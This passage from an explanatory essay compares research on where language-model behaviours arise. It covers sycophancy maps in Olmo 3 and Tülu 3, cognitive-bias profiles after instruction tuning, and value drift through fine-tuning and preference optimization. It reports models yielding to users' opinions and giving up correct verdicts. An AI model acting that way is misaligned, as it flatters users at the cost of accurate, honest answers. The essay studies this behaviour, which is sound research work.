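This matters to anyone auditing a model with limited time. Huang and Cai took the 20 percent of accounts on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most and tried to find them using other models. They found 90 percent of these accounts with the checkpoint after preference optimization and 50 percent with a sibling model. Random selection would find 20 percent.

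The sibling did fairly well here partly because this test didn't remove the influence of the unpressured answers. Removing that influence also makes considerably less of the released model's map look inherited. In the three post-training routes where the researchers separated it out, the unpressured answers of some pretraining checkpoints explained 30 to 45 percent of the variation in the map. The base models' low scores therefore apply only to the part of the map that those answers can't predict.

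The estimate also rises a little when the prediction includes the base model's internal activity. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, adding this activity removed another 17 to 18 percent of the error left after predicting from the unpressured answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it removed 7 percent. Some of this information is probably about the accounts themselves, since adding the activity of models from unrelated lineages also reduced the error, typically by up to about 10 percent.

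All these scores describe when a pattern appears. Training data, method and duration changed together from one stage to the next, so the scores don't show which of them was responsible. The margins of error also cover only the choice of accounts, and a second training run might produce a different map.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning alone

Huang and Cai also tested the five 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 that its developers trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Some inherited most of the map.

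The scores below show how well the same base model predicts each released model. They cover 13 ways of putting pressure on the model, so they differ slightly from the earlier scores. "Plain format" means the conversation had simple User and Assistant labels, and "chat format" means it had the special markers the released models use.

| Released model | Score of the base, plain format | Score of the base, chat format |
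|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning on a mixture | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Instruct | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Think | 0.04 | 0.03 |

All seven models had the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining cannot explain why one keeps nearly the whole map and another almost none of it. How much a model keeps from pretraining depends on how much the later training overwrites. Training on mathematics and code probably created little pressure to change the model's moral verdicts. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes already plausible outputs more likely.

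The exception is weaker in chat format than in plain format, because in chat format the base model predicts most of the map only for the versions trained on mathematics and code.

### Where the pattern follows pretraining

Itzhak and colleagues seem to contradict the sycophancy study. They also compared patterns, but concluded that pretraining was the main source.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan consists of single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds, which gave 12 models. To save computation, they trained only weights added to the models.

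They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. Most tests compared a neutral question with a version containing irrelevant information that might sway the answer. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74 percent. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent effect and a negative score means the opposite of the effect expected in people.

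Each model thus has a profile of 32 scores. The researchers grouped the profiles by pretrained network, then by instruction dataset, to see which grouping put similar models together. One measure was the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are tight and far apart.

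| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with different pretrained networks were 12 percent further apart than models with the same one. For instruction data, the difference was 4 percent. Pretraining therefore mattered more, as the researchers concluded, but the groups overlapped heavily (silhouette score 0.104). When the researchers used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the silhouette scores were closer together, at 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data.

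Random seeds account for some of the overlap. Three runs of OLMo-7B fine-tuned on Tulu-2, differing only in seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

Individual biases also behaved differently from the profile as a whole:

| Average score over three seeds | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
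| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, followed the pretrained network in all 12 models. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, followed the instruction data. The second result could be chance, since it is one bias out of 32, and the original OLMo assistant, which its developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02. But pretraining can "mainly" shape the profile without mainly shaping every bias in it.

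Measuring the amount of bias leads to yet another answer. Itzhak and colleagues report scores for three biases in the original models before and after fine-tuning. The scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.09 in the two base models and from −0.32 to 0.53 after fine-tuning. Five of the six were at least 0.13 further from zero than before. On this measure, most of the bias appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out, which would be a case of supply and selection, but they did not measure the latent bias directly.

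### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies seem to give opposite results for amount and pattern, but "pattern" means something different in each. In the sycophancy study, most of the sycophancy was already present in the base model, and its pattern formed later. In the bias study, most of the bias appeared in fine-tuning, while its pattern followed the pretrained network.

Itzhak and colleagues compared finished models with each other and did not test whether a base model's biases predict those of the assistant built on it. Huang and Cai did test this kind of prediction, but they did not report whether models that share a base give in on more similar sets of questions than models that share only their fine-tuning data.

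Both results could hold for the same models if siblings are only slightly alike and models that share only their instruction data are even less alike. Something like this seems to be the case, since the silhouette score for pretraining is low and siblings predict only 0.11 to 0.44 of each other's maps.

The studies also differ in what they control for and in how much post-training their models had. Huang and Cai removed any resemblance that the unpressured answers could explain. The bias scores subtract the answer to a neutral question, which is a weaker control, so some of that resemblance could remain. The models in the bias study had only supervised fine-tuning, done through add-on weights. After supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 maps were still far from their final form. A third training stage might have weakened the 12 models' resemblance to others with the same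 pretrained network.

So the studies don't contradict each other. To test whether sycophancy and cognitive biases differ in origin, researchers would need to put several base models through the same set of complete post-training recipes in a single experiment, and measure both behaviors in the same way before and after post-training. As with variance shares, the result would still depend on which base models and recipes they chose.

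### Unequal steps within post-training

"Post-training" is also too broad a term to identify a cause. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on contested subjects through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. They used base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, neutral or opposed.

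Supervised fine-tuning changed the positions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral response about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a neutral response by 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but the researchers classified 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat as neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca as supportive.

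Preference optimization on standard data usually had less effect than supervised fine-tuning, though Bhatia and colleagues somewhat understate the change when they call it minimal. With one method, SimPO, the probability of a supportive response about climate change rose by 0.27, more than some of the changes from supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers attribute the small changes to the data, because the better and worse responses in standard preference pairs usually differ in style and seldom in the position they take. To test this, they made pairs whose responses took opposing positions. When the pairs rewarded support for immigration, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs themselves, raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.53. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model, did not change it. The researchers think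 this is because PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and they found larger changes when they weakened the penalty.

The experiment shows that preference optimization can substantially change a model's positions, given the right pairs and the right method. A developer who had used only standard pairs might have concluded that it has little effect. The change should therefore be attributed to the particular combination of data and method rather than to preference optimization in general.

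Other behaviors depend on different steps. In the sycophancy study, the map of Olmo 3 Think was nearly final after supervised fine-tuning, while the maps of the two Instruct models changed greatly during preference optimization. In OLMo 2 32B, most of the map formed during reinforcement learning. *where do llm values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked Olmo's values by which ones it favored when two conflicted. The ranking changed significantly during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization for the Instruct model, less during supervised fine-tuning for the Think model, and least during reinforcement learning.

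### Stating where a behavior comes from

To say where a behavior originated, we therefore need to specify the behavior, the measure and the models being compared. Yielding to an opinion and giving up a correct answer are different behaviors, though both can be called "sycophancy". The amount of yielding and the item map are different measures of yielding to an opinion. The answer also depends on which models we compare, since the same base model predicted nearly all of one released model's map and almost none of another's.

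Take the common claim that sycophancy comes from post-training. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, we can replace it with two more precise claims:

- Amount: on 240 moral accounts, the base model already gave up a planted verdict 54 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. Post-training lowered this by roughly 15 points or less.
- Pattern: the base model's map removed 15 percent of the error in predicting which accounts the released model would yield on, beyond what the base model's unpressured answers could predict. The map after preference optimization removed 92 percent.

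The original claim is wrong about the amount but largely right about the pattern. Averaging the two results into a single percentage for post-training would be meaningless, because one is a change in how often the model yields and the other is a reduction in prediction error.

Both claims are about timing. A developer who wants to reduce the yielding needs to know a removal effect instead, such as how much less the model would yield if midtraining had contained no instructions.
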